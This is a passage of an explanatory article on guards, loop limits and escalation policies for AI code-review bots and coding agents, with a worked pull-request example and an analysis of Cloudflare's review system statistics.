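### How the guards themselves fail

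Bob's script posted duplicate review requests despite a guard against them. Before requesting a review from the review bot Greptile, the script checked whether it had already requested one. But GitHub limits how often programs can request data, and when it refused a data request, the script recorded zero earlier review requests and posted another. Bob changed the value recorded after an error from 0 to 99, so a failed check now prevents a new review request.

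Four hours later, duplicates appeared for a different reason. Two sessions checked the same pull request at nearly the same time, found no existing request, and each posted one. Bob added a lock for each pull request that only one session can hold at a time. The script also looks for the emoji that Greptile adds within about ten seconds of accepting a request.

Another function had the same error-handling mistake, and a separate script posted requests without using the repaired guard. Bob then sent every request through one program. Another loop began when Greptile acknowledged requests but never posted a review, so the script kept sending them. It now stops after three unanswered requests.

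A maintainer can combine these repairs in the following order:

1. Take the lock for the pull request, and stop if another session holds it.
2. Ask GitHub for earlier requests, and stop if the call fails.
3. Stop if a request is still waiting for a review.
4. After three unanswered requests, stop and tell a person.
5. Post the request and save a record of it before releasing the lock.

The last two steps go slightly beyond Bob's published code. When his script gives up, it reports "in-progress", which could leave everyone waiting for a review that isn't coming. The saved record covers the seconds between a session releasing the lock and its request appearing on GitHub. A file lock works only between programs that share the file, so workflows on GitHub's own servers would need the `concurrency` setting instead.

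One of Bob's repairs may not work as printed. It pipes GitHub's response to a second command and stops if the pipeline fails. Bash normally treats a pipeline as successful if its last command succeeds, so a failed call to GitHub can go unnoticed unless the script turns on `pipefail`. The best way to test this kind of guard is to make the call fail deliberately and confirm that the bot posts nothing.

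A bot that stops acting when it hits an error avoids spam, but the failure can be hard to notice. If Shelf's watcher can't save its records, it holds back new comments, so the pull request looks clean. Shelf tells users to treat that error as urgent. A guard that blocks an action should therefore alert someone if the fault continues.

A limit also has to cover the steps that repeat. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 repositories of agent programs for costly cycles with no effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. In one case, the program kept calling a model as long as the model's output included requests for web searches. The code had a `break` statement, but it ended only an inner loop. Cursor's limit of three fixes has a similar gap, because it doesn't apply if the bot puts each fix on a new branch or in a new pull request.

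### One policy on one pull request

Suppose someone reports that a photo taken on 29 February is missing from a program's monthly album. The maintainer writes a test that adds a photo with that date and looks for it in the album. The old code used a fixed list of month lengths. A coding agent replaces the list with a start and end time for each month, and the test passes. The project has the following policy:

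1. The fixer responds only to review bots A and B, after both have reviewed the latest commit.
2. It sorts each comment and changes the code only for valid ones.
3. CI runs the maintainer's test after each change. If the test fails, the exchange stops and the maintainer returns to the last version that passed.
4. The exchange ends when no valid comments remain or after three rounds.
5. The maintainer answers escalated comments and decides whether to merge.

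| Review | Bot | Comment | Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Test a 31-day month | Valid | The fixer adds a test |
| 1 | A | A photo without a date will cause a crash | False positive | The fixer points to code that rejects such photos |
| 1 | B | Translate the album titles | Out of scope | The fixer adds it to the maintainer's list |
| 1 | B | Use the camera's time zone | Escalate | The comment stays open for the maintainer |
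| 2 | B | Photos taken later on the last day are missing | Valid | The fixer includes everything before the next month starts |
| 2 | A | A photo without a date will cause a crash | False positive | The fixer links to its earlier answer |
| 3 | A | Include the end time itself, as before | Valid | The fixer includes midnight on the first of the next month |
| 4 | B | Photos from 1 March appear in February | Not sorted | The exchange has reached its cap, so the maintainer gets the comment |

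Bot B's comment in the second review exposes a gap in the maintainer's test. The test photo has a date but no time, so the program treats it as taken at midnight, exactly when the album's range ended. The reporter had taken the missing photo in the afternoon, and the first patch still left it out. Under a rule to stop as soon as the test passed, the exchange would have ended before any review. The maintainer should have used the reporter's photo in the test.

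The third change is a mistake that sorting didn't catch. Photos dated 1 March with no time now appear in February's album too, and the maintainer's test still passes. If the project had waited for the bots to stop on their own, the fixer might have kept switching between the two versions. Instead, the bots reach the cap and the disagreement goes to the maintainer, who restores the version from round 2, checks it with the reporter's photo and merges it.

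Contrast Security's rule would have involved the maintainer sooner. If each valid comment counted as blocking, the first two reviews would each have contained a blocking comment, so the exchange would have stopped before the second change. That would have prevented the mistake in round 3 but left the maintainer to arrange the fix for afternoon photos.

The request for translated titles goes on a list because automatically opening an issue for it might start the coding agent on another pull request. The maintainer can decide later whether anyone wants the feature.

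### Cloudflare's rules at scale

Cloudflare's system reviews merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), and engineers push the fixes. It uses up to seven specialised reviewers, depending on the size and risk of the change. Their instructions list what to ignore as well as what to report. For example, the security reviewer is told not to report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, or problems in code that the change doesn't affect.

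A coordinating agent combines duplicate findings and removes speculative or minor ones, checking the code when a finding is uncertain. The system approves a change that has a single warning if there is no risk to production, and blocks a change that has a critical finding. An engineer can force an approval, such as for an urgent repair, by commenting "break glass".

When new commits arrive, the coordinator receives its earlier comments and the engineers' replies. It accepts a reply of "won't fix". If an engineer disagrees with a finding, the coordinator evaluates the reason and either closes the thread or replies with a counterargument. Most reviewers have a five-minute limit, and the whole group has a 25-minute limit. These limits apply to each review, so they don't restrict how many times the system can review the same change.

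From 10 March to 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, an average of about 2.7 each. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. A company can therefore run repeated AI reviews quickly across thousands of repositories, but these figures don't measure how many of the findings were correct or how many bugs the system kept out of production. Cloudflare also gives no comparison with merge requests that didn't use the system.

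Cloudflare is proudest that engineers used "break glass" to override its system on only 0.6% of merge requests. But the system approves most merge requests with only minor problems, so many engineers had no reason to override it. The share of blocked merge requests that engineers overrode would be more informative, but Cloudflare doesn't report it.

Cloudflare's review system produced about 1.2 findings per review, which the company attributes partly to its instructions about what to ignore. That average may count some problems more than once, because the coordinator has to repeat any unfixed finding. Cloudflare writes that its security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but its table lists 6,460 critical findings among the code-quality reviewer's 74,898, or 8.6%. Measuring the benefit of repeat reviews would require turning them off for a random sample of merge requests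 and comparing the bugs people later found in each group.
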